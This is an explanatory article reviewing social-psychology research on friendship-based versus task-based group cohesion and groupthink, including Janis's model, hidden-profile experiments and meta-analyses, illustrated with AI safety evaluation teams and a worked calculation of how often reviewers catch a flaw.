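# Social-emotional and task cohesion in the AI safety community and their effects on decision quality

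## What are social-emotional and task cohesion?

Group cohesion is the pull that keeps people in a group. Social psychologists have studied it since about 1950 and have disagreed for most of that time over whether it is one thing or several. Social-emotional cohesion (social cohesion for short) is based on liking, friendship and emotional support among members, while task cohesion is based on their commitment to the group's shared work. Either can hold a group together for years, but they may affect the quality of its decisions differently. A 1994 meta-analysis of earlier experiments linked poorer decisions to friendship more than to commitment to the work.

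The AI safety community consists of the people who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, in AI companies, non-profits, universities, government institutes and funding bodies. It grew partly out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and the rationalist community around the forum LessWrong. Much of its work now happens in research teams. Friendship, the work itself, or both may hold its members together. They make decisions, such as whom to fund or whether a model is safe to release, in which an unspoken doubt could have serious consequences.

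### One force or several

In 1950, the psychologist Leon Festinger described cohesion as "the resultant forces which are acting on the members to stay in a group". Most later researchers accepted this description, according to *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* (Mullen and Copper, 1995), a meta-analysis for the US Army. In mechanics, a resultant is the single force that several forces add up to, so Festinger's description covers only the combined effect of everything that bears on whether a member stays. It doesn't separate, for example, a researcher's fondness for her colleagues from her boredom with the project or her pleasure at having the institute's name on her CV.

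But in a book of the same year with Stanley Schachter and Kurt Back, he traced cohesion to interpersonal attraction (the members like one another), commitment to the group's task, and group pride (the value people place on the group's standing and on belonging to it). Mullen and Copper point out that each would give members a different reason to make an effort. People might work hard for colleagues they like, because they enjoy the task, or for the pleasure of belonging to a successful group.

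The distinction didn't last long. By 1951 Schachter was arguing that, whatever cohesion is based on, "the consequences of increasing group cohesiveness are identical". Experimenters could now create cohesion in whichever way was easiest and treat the result as a finding about cohesion in general. Measurement became very loose. Mullen and Copper quote Mudrack, who later re-examined 25 studies that an earlier review had grouped together. No two had measured cohesion in the same way, and of the 23 he could trace, 15 had made no specific attempt to measure it at all.

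Early evidence counted against the single-force view. Tziner (1982), in *Differential Effects of Group Cohesiveness Types*, revived an objection that the sociologists Gross and Martin had raised thirty years before. If cohesion were one thing, different measures of it should agree. In Back's 1951 experiment, the correlations between three indices of cohesion ranged from 0.69 to −0.37, and the same group could rank high on one index and low on another. A 1959 replication by Eisman also found no significant correlations among its measures. Poor measures would also fail to agree, so these results can't prove that there are separate kinds of cohesion, though a negative correlation is some evidence against there being only one.

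### Tziner's distinction

Tziner distinguished two kinds of cohesion by what people want from the group. In a group with socio-emotional cohesion, people value membership for the recognition, security and company it gives them, and the activities are mostly an occasion for being together. Instrumental cohesion arises when people need one another to reach goals they couldn't reach alone, and personal liking matters little. His example is a university senate or an army's high command. People badly want to belong to such bodies but may not care for the other members at all, so these groups are highly cohesive if cohesion means wanting to belong, but hardly cohesive if it means liking one another.

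Tziner then reread Back's experiment with this in mind. Back had asked people to write stories about pictures, discuss them in a group, and write them again. He based cohesion on mutual liking in some groups and on the task in others, and made it either high or low within each kind. Among groups based on liking, the more cohesive ones talked for longer, averaging 449 seconds against 412.5, while among task-based groups the more cohesive ones talked for less time, averaging 321 seconds against 415.5. Tziner's explanation is that friends enjoy the conversation itself, while people who have come to get something done see talking as time taken from the task. He gives the averages without a significance test, and offers his wider claims about the two types as propositions for others to test. If the pattern is real, greater cohesion can lengthen or shorten a discussion, depending on what the cohesion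 is based on.

Tziner's instrumental type differs somewhat from what later writers mean by task cohesion. Tziner counts prestige as instrumental because he sees status as a personal goal that a group can serve, whereas Mullen and Copper treat group pride as a separate component. More importantly, a group can serve personal goals that differ from its own. Someone who stays on a project for the salary, or to help her next job application, has an instrumental reason to stay but may have no commitment to the work. Task cohesion in the narrower sense requires that she care whether the project succeeds. Instrumental reasons for staying and commitment to the work would be easy to confuse in a field where a job at a well-known laboratory carries status.

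Group identification is a separate concept that means seeing oneself as a member of the group. A person can identify with a group without having friends in it, and some researchers think identification explains bad group decisions better than friendship does.

### Two scales, not one

A monthly reading group of old friends can have high social cohesion and low task cohesion. Half the members may not have opened the book, and nobody would mind much if the group switched to films, but it would probably fold if the three best-liked members moved away. Five strangers hired by an institute to test whether an AI model can help an amateur write malware can have high task cohesion and low social cohesion. They want the evaluation done properly and will work late to finish it, but they know almost nothing about each other's lives and will go their separate ways when the report is out.

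Social-emotional and task cohesion are separate dimensions, so a group can be high or low on both. If the evaluators stayed together for four years, shared a house, and went to each other's weddings while caring as much as ever about the tests, they would be high on both. An example of a group low on both is a committee whose members attend only because their manager insists and avoid each other at lunch.

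If a close-knit and dedicated team makes a bad decision, that case alone can't show whether the closeness, the dedication, or neither was to blame. To separate them, a researcher needs to compare groups that differ in one kind of cohesion but are similar in the other. Because the two kinds are distinct, a finding that friendship goes with worse decisions would not be a reason for a team to become less committed to its work.

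### Janis's model of groupthink

The worry about cohesion and bad decisions comes mainly from the psychologist Irving Janis. In *Groupthink*, an essay from the early 1970s, he asked how able advisers could have approved such failures as the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared these with two decisions he thought had gone well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He concluded that in the failures, the members' wish to agree had overridden their realistic appraisal of the alternatives. He proposed as a rule that the more "amiability and esprit de corps" there is in a policy-making group, the greater this danger.

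The full model is a causal chain, which Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out link by link. At the start stand the antecedents, and cohesion is the main one. Janis held that a moderate to high level of it was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Some of the other antecedents are faults in how the group is set up:

- The group is insulated from outsiders.
- Its leader is directive, and pushes a preferred answer instead of staying impartial.
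- It has no methodical procedure for working through a decision.
- Its members have similar backgrounds and share an ideology.

The other antecedents concern the situation. An outside threat puts the members under stress, and they see little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's. Their confidence may also be low because of recent failures, the difficulty of the task, or the lack of any option that seems morally right. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of the research, notes that Janis's first list had only four antecedents (cohesion, insulation, lack of impartial leadership, and lack of method). Janis added homogeneity and stress later, inferring them from the Watergate cover-up.

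Together, these conditions make members seek agreement, which shows in eight symptoms. The group feels invulnerable, believes in its own morality, explains away warnings, and holds crude stereotypes of its opponents. Members censor their own doubts, assume that everyone agrees, and pressure dissenters to conform. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the rest.

Several symptoms of groupthink appear in Janis's account of Arthur Schlesinger. Schlesinger objected strongly to the Bay of Pigs plan in a memorandum to President Kennedy and the Secretary of State, but said almost nothing in the meetings, and later reproached himself for his silence. He described a mood of assumed consensus, although the president and his two senior secretaries held widely differing assumptions about the plan. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, acted as a mindguard. At a birthday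 party for his wife, he took Schlesinger aside, heard his reasons, and told him not to push the matter.

Janis thought that as a group becomes more cohesive, its members feel a stronger inner reluctance to spoil its unity, so they come to believe the proposal is sound and stop looking for objections. He did not think they keep quiet mainly because they fear punishment, and he accepted evidence that members who feel accepted conform less in the open, since they have less to fear from speaking up.

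The chain ends in defective decision-making. The group considers too few alternatives and too few of its own objectives. It doesn't re-examine the risks of its preferred option or the merits of those it rejected. It searches poorly for information, favours information that supports its choice, and makes no plan for setbacks. These defects make a good outcome less likely, but not impossible.

### What Janis meant by cohesion

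Janis did not separate social from task cohesion as later researchers did. In his essay, he groups together a cosy "we-feeling", friendship cliques, loyalty to policies already chosen, and pride in a lofty mission. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, read him as meaning the desire for the rewards of belonging to a pleasant or prestigious group. This reading combines liking and group pride but leaves out the group's work. Other readings are possible, and critics had complained since 1980 that he never made the term clear.

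The dispute over Watergate shows why the definition of cohesion matters. Bertram Raven studied the ties among twelve men around President Nixon and found that many of them did not like each other, though they were desperate to be in the group and loyal to its leader. According to Esser, Janis replied that the real decision-making group had only five members, who did get on during the crucial period. Whether Nixon's White House was cohesive therefore depends on whom you include and on whether cohesion means liking or wanting to belong. Nobody can test a theory that makes cohesion its main cause without first settling both questions. Experimenters who tried had to settle them for themselves. Some compared friends with strangers, while others offered a prize for the best group.

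### Decision quality and group performance

Janis's model is about decision quality, meaning how well a group weighs its options, information and risks, or how highly experts rate its choice. Aldag and Fuller observe that the model leaves out other things people might want from a group decision, such as whether members will stick to it.

Esser describes several ways psychologists have measured decision quality. In the "Lost at Sea" task, a group ranks items saved from a burning ship by their value for survival, and the experimenter compares its ranking with one by experts. In other tasks, the group proposes an open-ended solution, which raters score, though they don't always agree very well. Researchers can also assess the decision process by giving each member a fact that nobody else has and observing whether anyone mentions it.

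A good process can still end badly, but Herek, Janis and Huth found a link between process and outcome when they scored 19 international crises in which American presidents had to make a decision. The more defects there were in the deliberations, the worse the outcome tended to be for US interests and for international conflict. This supports the last link in the model, though in a fairly small set of cases.

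Group performance is broader than decision quality and means how much or how well a group produces. Mullen and Copper accepted any objective indicator of output, or a rating by someone outside the group. Some of the studies that Tziner reviews measured the bombing accuracy of 94 air crews and the accident rates and production costs of factory teams. Such work has little in common with choosing between policies. A bomber crew, for example, needs skill and coordination but doesn't usually debate whether to attack the target.

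Mullen and Copper found a small positive correlation, about 0.25, between cohesion and performance overall. This is consistent with the worry that friendship can harm decisions, because performance and decision quality are different outcomes. The five evaluators could do excellent work by most measures, running every test on time, writing a clear report, and pleasing the institute that hired them, and still recommend the release of a dangerous model because the one person who doubted the test design never brought it up.

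## How could each kind of cohesion change what a group decides?

For a group to correct a flaw in its plan, someone must notice the flaw and point it out, the others must take it seriously, and the group must then change the plan. Friendship and commitment to the work can each help or hinder at every step. For example, a group of friends might be bad at noticing problems but good at talking about them, and you couldn't tell either from the group's overall record. There is experimental evidence on some of these effects, while others are only plausible.

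### Noticing the flaw

Friends often get their information from the same places. If the five evaluators went to the same workshops and argue about AI at the same dinners, they have probably formed the same idea of what a dangerous model looks like, and they will tend to overlook the same things. People may also look less hard for problems when they want to get along with someone.

Loyd, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *Social Category Diversity Promotes Premeeting Elaboration*, tested the second idea with 26 students, all women, who read a murder case and chose one of three suspects. The researchers then told each student that she was about to meet a partner, who didn't actually exist, and that this partner had chosen a different suspect and supported either her own political party or the other one. She wrote a statement of her view for the partner to read, and coders rated from 1 to 7 how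 thoroughly it dealt with the evidence. Students who expected a partner from their own party averaged 3.32, compared with 5.13 for those who expected one from the other party, and they cared more about getting along relative to finding the right answer.

In a second experiment, with 160 students, the researchers told some of them that it was extremely important to get along with their partner. This instruction lowered the average from 4.76 to 4.09 among students facing someone from the other party. It did not lower the average among those facing someone from their own party, who averaged 4.24 with the instruction and 3.80 without it. In a third experiment, pairs who disagreed and came from different social groups prepared more thoroughly than pairs from the same group, and then made better decisions.

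The experiments make it plausible that wanting to be liked makes people prepare less well for a disagreement. They don't test lasting friendship, though, since even a partner from the participant's own party was a stranger. And because the partner was going to read the statement, a thin one could reflect tact as much as shallow thinking.

Friendship could also help people notice problems. An evaluator who has worked with a colleague for years may know that the colleague rushes the statistics before a deadline, and will check those first. Friends also talk about work outside meetings, which gives them more chances to turn a vague worry into a specific one.

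Commitment to the task should help more directly, because someone who cares whether an evaluation is right will reread the logs. But she will tend to look for flaws in the work as the team has defined it. A team that wants to know whether a model can help an amateur write malware may carefully check the prompts, the scoring and the choice of amateurs, but never ask whether amateurs are the people to worry about. Selection makes this worse, because people who doubt that the question matters tend to leave the team or never join it, so the remaining members are the least likely to see a problem with the premise.

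### Speaking up

Raising a doubt with a friend puts the friendship at risk. Loyd and colleagues cite earlier research in which people concerned about a relationship were less likely to disagree or appear at odds with others. The risk is larger if the two friends also share a house or a social circle, because a falling-out would affect their lives outside work. Aldag and Fuller describe an experiment by Courtright that fits this only in part. He told some groups of students that they would be compatible and others that they would probably not like each other. The first groups disagreed less, but only when he had also asked for cooperation and stressed that time was short.

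On the other hand, trust makes criticism safer. A close friend can say "this test doesn't measure anything" and be fairly sure that the other person will take it as criticism of the test rather than of them. A newcomer can't be sure of that, and may wait to say it until she knows people better.

Friendship should make people more candid if they are confident it will survive an argument, and less candid if they want to be liked and aren't sure that they are. The students in the murder-case experiments were in the second position, because they still had to build a relationship and couldn't yet rely on one.

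Strong task cohesion can make criticism part of the job. If a team of evaluators shares the goal of finding faults, a member who spots one and keeps quiet has failed at her work, and a colleague whose test is criticised has less reason to take it personally. But if the shared goal is to finish, an objection means delay, and the person who raises it can seem to care less than the others do. The more cohesive task-based groups in Back's experiment talked less, and they may have left some objections unspoken.

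Doubts about the goal itself are probably the hardest to voice. A colleague who reports a bug in a test's scoring sounds committed to the work, but one who says the team shouldn't be running the test can sound like they're about to resign.

### Facts that only one member holds

Even people who aren't afraid to speak can fail to share what they know, because the conversation never gets to it. Suppose all five evaluators know the same three reasons for releasing a model, and each also knows one reason against release that the other four don't. Each evaluator sees three reasons for and one against, but together they have three for and five against. Psychologists call it a hidden profile when a group's combined information favours one option but what each member knows favours another. The group will find the better option only if its members pool what they know.

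In the original experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), students in groups of four chose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. In 18 groups, every member read everything, and 83% of these groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his eight good ones, a different two for each person. Only 18% of these groups chose A, although the members had the full list between them and the experimenters had warned them that others might know things they didn't.

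Part of Stasser and Titus's explanation is that the more members know a fact, the more likely one of them is to remember and mention it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of bringing it up, a group of five has an 83% chance of hearing a fact they all know, but only a 30% chance of hearing one that a single member knows. People also tend to recall and argue for whatever supports the option they already prefer. Neither process requires friendship, and the students, who were grouped at random, had no strong ties to protect. A team can therefore lose vital information without groupthink.

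A common goal does not solve the problem either. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) gave all the members of a group the same preferences and added financial incentives, but the groups still chose an inferior option most of the time. Money is a weak substitute for commitment to a cause, but the result suggests that wanting the same thing is not enough to make members share what they know. Explicit instructions may also not be enough. BCcampus' *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, cites a 1989 experiment in which the bias persisted even though participants were told to review all the facts and keep their initial preferences to themselves.

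Knowing one another does seem to help when members hold different information. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale (1996), in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups of three a murder mystery to solve. When everyone had all the evidence, groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect. But when each member held unique clues, groups did best if two or all three members already knew each other. These groups pooled their information, while strangers tended to combine the judgements they had formed before the discussion. This is some of the clearest evidence that personal ties can improve a decision, and it comes from the situation where groups have the most to gain from discussion. However, familiarity is a weaker tie than close friendship, and groups did well even when one member was a stranger to the other two.

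*Information Sharing and Team Performance*, a 2009 meta-analysis by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, is the largest body of evidence on sharing, covering 72 studies and 4,795 groups. It distinguishes uniqueness, or how far members bring out facts that the others lack, from openness, or how freely and broadly they talk about the work. Uniqueness had a correlation of 0.50 with team performance, and openness 0.32. But groups spent far more of their discussion on what everyone already knew. The correlation between common knowledge and discussion time was 0.69, where an even split would give roughly zero. Whether to release a model is often a question of judgement with no demonstrably right answer. For questions of that kind the correlation was 0.86, though only four studies dealt with them.

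Eleven of the studies also measured cohesion. Its correlation with information sharing was 0.20 overall, 0.31 for openness, and 0.11 for unique information. So cohesive groups talk more freely, but they are barely more likely to share what only one member knows, which is more closely tied to performance. For the five evaluators, this would mean that a lively, friendly meeting is weak evidence that someone has mentioned the crucial fact.

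These correlations don't separate friendship from commitment to the task, and they can't establish causation. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch treat cohesion as a result of sharing. The gap between 0.31 and 0.11 may also be partly due to method, because studies of openness often relied on members' own reports, while studies of uniqueness more often controlled who knew what. Jarrett (2009), in *How to improve group decision making*, a summary for the British Psychological Society, makes the stronger claim that groups that talked more shared less unique information. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch write that the existing studies did not allow them to consider openness and uniqueness jointly, so their results don't support that claim.

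Members who resembled each other also shared more information (a correlation of 0.22). Teams therefore tend to share less when their members have different training, even though those members have the most to tell each other.

### Getting a hearing

Raising an objection may not change a group's decision. In the 1985 experiment, 25 groups began with three members in favour of one candidate and the fourth in favour of another, and none of them chose the fourth member's candidate. Seven groups chose the best candidate when information was scattered, and all seven had at least two members who favoured him from the start. The participants were students with little at stake, but the results are discouraging for anyone who thinks one honest dissenter is enough. The textbook chapter suggests this happens because members repeatedly hear the facts they have in common and so come to see them as more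 valid.

Friendship can give a lone dissenter more weight. If the others like her and know that she doesn't raise trivial points, they will probably consider her objection. But the same loyalty can protect the work she is criticising. Suppose the test designer's closest friend is also on the team and knows how much effort went into the design. He may defend it harder than the evidence warrants without noticing. An outsider who makes the same criticism could then find both of them arguing against her, when only one or neither would have done so on the merits.

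People who care mainly about the work have a reason to listen to whoever is right, including someone they dislike. But a team that is sure of its goal can dismiss an objection to that goal as out of scope, even politely and in good faith. For example, an evaluator who asks whether amateurs are the right people to test may be told that the question is interesting but belongs in another project.

### Changing the plan

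Discussion can make a group less willing to change its mind. When Stasser and Titus set up the information so that most members would initially prefer Candidate B, his support rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after it. After discussion, members remembered more facts in favour of the winner than before, but not significantly more against him, although their colleagues had plenty of negative facts to share.

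Friendship can make a group reluctant to change its plan, because doing so may mean telling a friend that six months of his work has to go. The group may settle for a footnote about limitations instead. But friendship can also help, since it is easier to admit a mistake to people who will still like you afterwards. Commitment to the work can likewise help or hurt. People who want the right answer will run the test again, but those who have given up their weekends to finish the work have a strong motive to believe that a small fix is enough.

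Friendship probably helps a group carry out a plan once it has settled on one. Chung, Lount and colleagues combined 26 studies in *Friends With Performance Benefits* and found that groups of friends outperformed groups of acquaintances by about a third of a standard deviation. The advantage was especially large when the aim was to maximise output, according to *Teams work better with a little help from your friends* (Grabmeier, 2017), a news report on the same research. But a group that works well together will also carry out a bad plan more quickly.

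### Five reviewers and one flaw

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much these effects could matter. Five reviewers read a safety report that contains a serious flaw, and each has the same independent chance of noticing it. A reviewer who notices the flaw may not mention it, and the group catches it if at least one reviewer does.

The chance that a given reviewer raises the flaw is the chance of noticing it times the chance of speaking after noticing. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that she doesn't raise it. Multiplying that by itself five times over gives the chance that nobody does, so the chance that the group catches the flaw is:

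1 − (1 − noticing × speaking)^5

If each of the five reviewers has a 40% chance of noticing the flaw and a 30% chance of mentioning it once they notice, each has a 12% chance of raising it. The chance that at least one of them raises it is 1 − 0.88^5, or about 47%.

| Situation | Chance of noticing | Chance of speaking after noticing | Chance the group catches the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full candour | 0.40 | 100% | 92% |
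| Mostly silence | 0.40 | 30% | 47% |
| Some trust | 0.40 | 60% | 75% |
| High trust | 0.40 | 90% | 89% |
| Flaw in a shared premise, full candour | 0.05 | 100% | 23% |

If friendship silences people, it can halve the group's chance of catching the flaw. If it builds trust and raises from 60% to 90% the chance that someone who notices the flaw speaks up, the group's chance of catching it rises from 75% to 89%. Friendship could have the first effect in some groups and the second in others. It could also help and hurt the same group, because friends who trust each other enough to speak up may also have read the same things, which could make them less likely to notice the flaw. If each member's chance of noticing it falls from 40% to about 27%, the whole gain from the extra trust disappears.

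The last row shows the typical failure of task cohesion. These reviewers already voice every concern they have, so more candour can't help them. They still miss the flaw more than three times out of four because it lies in an assumption they all share. Adding one outspoken outsider who doesn't share that assumption, and who notices the flaw with probability 0.4, would raise detection from 23% to 54%.

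The formula also assumes that the group takes a flaw seriously when only one person raises it. If at least two people must raise it, the group catches the flaw 66% of the time instead of 92% with full candour, and only 11% of the time instead of 47% with 30% candour, so silence does much more damage in a group that ignores lone dissenters.

Independence is the least realistic assumption, and it overstates how many flaws the group catches. Suppose that the five reviewers share a blind spot that hides half of all flaws, and that each reviewer notices each of the other flaws with probability 0.8. One reviewer alone would still catch 40% of flaws on average, but even with full candour the group would now catch only 50% instead of 92%. Silence can be correlated as well. If people's willingness to speak depends on the mood of the meeting, so that everyone who has noticed the flaw speaks in 30%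 of meetings and nobody does in the rest, detection falls from 47% to 28%. Close friends and devoted colleagues both have reasons to see the same things and to fall silent together, so a calculation that treats them as independent will usually be too optimistic.

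## What did the studies that separated the two kinds find?

Most experiments on groupthink create cohesion in only one way and compare those groups with less cohesive ones, so they can't show whether friendship or commitment to the task made the difference. A few researchers have separated the two, either by varying both in one experiment or by sorting earlier studies according to how each produced cohesion. Their results generally favour task cohesion, but they measured different outcomes, and only one of the two main meta-analyses is about the quality of decisions.

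### An experiment that varied both

Bernthal and Insko (1993), in *Cohesiveness without Groupthink*, used a two-by-two design that combined high or low social-emotional cohesion (how much members like each other) with high or low task cohesion (how committed they are to the task). Because the design varies each kind of cohesion while holding the other constant, it can separate their effects.

Members reported the lowest levels of groupthink symptoms in their own groups when social cohesion was low and task cohesion was high. The five evaluators would be a group of this kind.

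The experiment measured the groupthink symptoms that members perceived, not the quality of their decisions. Some symptoms are hard for members to notice. Someone who keeps a doubt to herself knows it, but someone who wrongly believes that everyone agrees has no reason to report an illusion of unanimity. A friendly group that was completely convinced by its own plan might therefore report few symptoms, and the experiment would then understate the harm. The experiment could also overstate the harm, because people who notice pressure to agree may resist it, and a group with many symptoms can still reach the right answer.

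A team of old friends also can't easily become strangers, so the useful comparison for them is between committed and uncommitted friends. The finding that committed strangers reported the lowest levels of the four kinds of group doesn't show how those two compare.

### The meta-analysis of decision quality

The evidence that friendship within a group harms its decisions comes mainly from *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making* (Mullen, Anthony and colleagues, 1994). The paper pooled earlier tests of the groupthink hypothesis (nine laboratory studies, by Esser's count) to test whether more cohesive groups made worse decisions.

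Overall, Mullen and colleagues found no significant effect of cohesion on decision quality. This counts against the popular version of groupthink, in which closeness alone makes groups decide badly. It is weaker evidence against Janis's own theory, because he held that cohesion leads to groupthink only in combination with other conditions, and an experiment that varies cohesion alone may not include them.

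Mullen and colleagues then looked for conditions under which cohesion did go with worse decisions. They found that it did when groups had a directive leader, as Janis had predicted, and when groups were larger. The kind of cohesion also mattered. Cohesion did more harm in studies that based it more on interpersonal attraction, and less in studies that based it more on commitment to the task or on group pride.

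This last result goes beyond Janis, who had grouped liking, loyalty and pride together. But it shows only that the effect of cohesion became worse as the share of attraction rose. That could happen if attraction-based cohesion was harmful and task-based cohesion neutral, or if attraction-based cohesion was neutral and task-based cohesion helpful. Esser reads the data as suggesting that a negative correlation "may exist" when cohesion rests on attraction and the group is large.

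### How coding old experiments can separate the two

The original experimenters had mostly not set out to compare friendship with commitment, so the comparison relied on ratings of their procedures. Brian Mullen led both meta-analyses, and Mullen and Copper describe the method in the one on performance. Four judges read how each experimenter had created cohesion and rated, from 0 to 100, how much the procedure involved attraction, commitment to the task, and group pride. The judges agreed well about attraction (the average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.84), less about commitment (0.60), and least about pride (0.47). Averaging the four judges' ratings makes all three measures more reliable than these figures suggest.

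The judges' ratings show that the procedures mixed attraction with commitment. Courtright told students that they would be compatible with the rest of their group, and the judges gave this procedure 50 for attraction and 34 for commitment, even though it seems to manipulate only liking. A procedure from a 1972 study by Bhatara scored 80 for attraction and 74 for commitment.

With ratings in hand, a reviewer can ask whether the studies that relied more on attraction had different results from the rest. Here are five invented studies:

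| Study | Attraction rating | Effect of cohesion on decision quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | −0.30 |
| B | 60 | +0.05 |
| C | 50 | −0.15 |
| D | 30 | +0.10 |
| E | 20 | +0.30 |

The average effect is exactly zero, but the correlation between the two columns is −0.88. Cohesion goes with worse decisions in the studies that relied heavily on liking and with better ones in the studies that relied on it least. These effects cancel out, so a reviewer who looked only at the average would conclude that cohesion makes no difference. Mullen and colleagues found the same general pattern for decision quality, with no overall effect and a downward slope for attraction.

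The method compares studies that differ in more than their attraction ratings. Experimenters who used friends may also have set a harder problem or used larger groups. One component's effect can also be mistaken for another's. If the procedures that scored high on attraction tended to score low on commitment, low commitment to the task could explain the apparent harm from friendship. Some of the performance data did show this pattern of scores, as the figures below show.

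### Four experiments close up

The individual experiments on friendship and groupthink found weaker effects than the pooled slope. Flowers published one of the first in 1977. According to Aldag and Fuller, teams of undergraduates dealt with a crisis over school personnel. The high-cohesion teams were made up of students who already knew each other, and the low-cohesion teams of strangers. Flowers had trained some leaders to be open and others to be closed, which meant pressing for their own solution and for a unanimous decision. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether the students knew each other made no difference. Janis feared the combination of acquaintances and a closed leader most, but those teams did no worse than the leadership alone would explain.

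Courtright's 1978 experiment did not use groups with real ties, but told groups that they would or wouldn't get on. He also told some groups that arguing was the best way to solve a problem, told others to cooperate because time was short, and gave the rest only the time limit. The groups had to decide how the University of Iowa should recruit new students. He counted the solutions that members proposed and how often they agreed and disagreed, and assessed the quality of the decision. The only significant result was a change in how members talked, with less disagreement in groups told both that they would get on and that they should cooperate. In Mullen and Copper's table, the effect of his cohesion manipulation on performance is 0.018, which is almost zero. Courtright nevertheless concluded that Janis's theory was "essentially correct".

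Callaway and Esser (1984) come closest to showing that a cohesive group can make a worse decision. They varied cohesion, using false feedback about compatibility, and whether groups had adequate procedures for reaching a decision. According to Esser's later review, their first analysis found no significant effects. They then set aside the assigned conditions and sorted the groups into three levels of cohesion based on members' own reports. In this analysis, groups with medium cohesion made the best decisions. Highly cohesive groups without adequate procedures tended to make the worst decisions and disagreed the least. Highly cohesive groups in general were the most confident.

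This is the pattern you'd expect from groupthink, and a peak at moderate cohesion would help explain why simple comparisons of high and low cohesion find nothing. But sorting groups by self-report, unlike random assignment, doesn't ensure that they differ only by chance before the experiment begins. Members may have called their group cohesive because the discussion had gone smoothly, perhaps because nobody had raised a difficult point. In that case the lack of disagreement would have produced the feeling of cohesion.

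Leana's 1985 experiment points to the opposite conclusion. The cohesive groups were students who had already worked together on class projects, and leaders either pushed a solution or encouraged everyone to take part. The only significant effect of cohesion was that groups without a shared history mentioned fewer of the facts they had. Esser's review counts this as more self-censorship in the non-cohesive groups, the reverse of Janis's prediction. Similarly, in the murder-mystery study by Gruenfeld and colleagues, people who knew each other were better at pooling scattered clues. Class projects create a habit of working together as well as any liking, so Leana's cohesive groups may also have had some task cohesion.

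In Leana's study, the leader's style mattered much more than the group's history. Groups with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions and went along with the leader's choice, but their members privately agreed with it less. If each member took the others' consent for real agreement, this would be pluralistic ignorance, and it could have arisen without any friendship among them.

Two other studies in Esser's review complicate the link between cohesion and silence. In 1982, Fodor and Smith tried to create cohesion by promising a reward to the best group, which gives people a reason to work together but not to like each other. They found no effect of cohesion. Moorhead and Montanari reported in 1986 that more cohesive groups censored themselves less and considered more alternatives, but discouraged dissent more. These findings are compatible, since people who feel at home in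 a group may say what they think more readily and also put more pressure on anyone who disagrees. If so, the people who stay silent could mainly be those who feel least secure.

Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, conclude that cohesion as mutual attraction had little effect in such experiments, few of which produced low-quality decisions. Directive leaders did narrow the discussion, but this generally didn't depend on how cohesive the group was. The pooled analysis, however, found cohesion to be worse under directive leadership. Pooling can reveal an effect that each small experiment is too weak to detect, but it can also pick up other differences between the experiments that used directive leaders and those that didn't. We can't tell from these results which happened here. In 1992, Turner and colleagues did produce poor decisions by creating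 cohesion with group labels instead of friendship and threatening the members' self-esteem. Identity is therefore a possible rival explanation for those decisions.

### Performance gives a different picture

Mullen and Copper studied performance, for which there is much more evidence. They combined 66 tests from 49 papers, covering 8,702 people, and in 61 of the tests the more cohesive groups did better. The average correlation of about 0.25 means that cohesion accounts for roughly 6% of the differences in performance. It varied a great deal by type of group:

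- Sports teams: 0.54
- Military groups: 0.23
- Other real groups: 0.20
- Groups that researchers had put together for a study and whose cohesion they measured with a questionnaire: 0.16

A research team is more like the "other real groups" than a hockey team, so it would be a mistake to apply the figure for sports teams to a laboratory. The correlation also shrank as groups grew. Similarly, in the decision studies, cohesion became more harmful in larger groups.

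To find out which component mattered, Mullen and Copper scored each study on attraction, commitment and pride. They used the judges' ratings for experiments and the share of items about each component for questionnaires. They then removed the overlap between components. For attraction, they predicted each study's score from its commitment and pride scores and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If studies where this difference is higher also show a stronger link between cohesion and performance, attraction contributes something beyond commitment and pride.

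| Component | Experiments, overlap included | Experiments, overlap removed | Questionnaire studies, overlap included | Questionnaire studies, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal attraction | 0.27 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.04 |
| Commitment to the task | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Group pride | 0.40 | 0.18 | −0.08 | −0.04 |

These figures show how the mix of questions in a cohesion questionnaire related to the strength of the link between cohesion and performance. They are not correlations between friendship and performance. Studies whose questionnaires had more questions about the task tended to find a stronger link, even after allowing for the other questions (0.20 for commitment). Having more questions about liking made almost no difference (0.04 for attraction).

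Before the adjustment, attraction had a negative figure in the questionnaire studies, which made liking seem to weaken the link between cohesion and performance. This was mostly because questionnaires have limited space, so those with more questions about liking tended to have fewer about the task. The negative figure disappeared once Mullen and Copper allowed for this. In the experiments, attraction had looked useful because procedures that make people like each other often make them keener on the task too.

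The figure for commitment is well supported in the questionnaire studies but less so in the experiments, where chance alone would produce a figure at least that large about 8% of the time on a one-sided test. The 23 experimental tests come from only six papers, by a count of their table. What counted as commitment is also a problem, because one of the sample items is "Satisfied with performance of group", and members of a winning team will naturally be satisfied with its performance whether or not commitment helped it win.

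Five of the studies in the same table measured liking and task commitment separately in the same teams. In a study of college ice hockey, performance correlated at 0.42 with liking and 0.78 with commitment. For women's field hockey teams the figures were 0.74 and 0.88, and in a study from 1952 they were 0.33 and 0.59. In the other two, both of sports teams, liking and commitment correlated about equally with performance. Each study covered only 9 to 21 teams, so the exact values mean little. Still, liking went with better performance in every study, and the correlation was large in most. The performance studies support the claim that liking doesn't matter once commitment is accounted for, but not the claim that friendly teams do worse.

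### Friends with and without commitment

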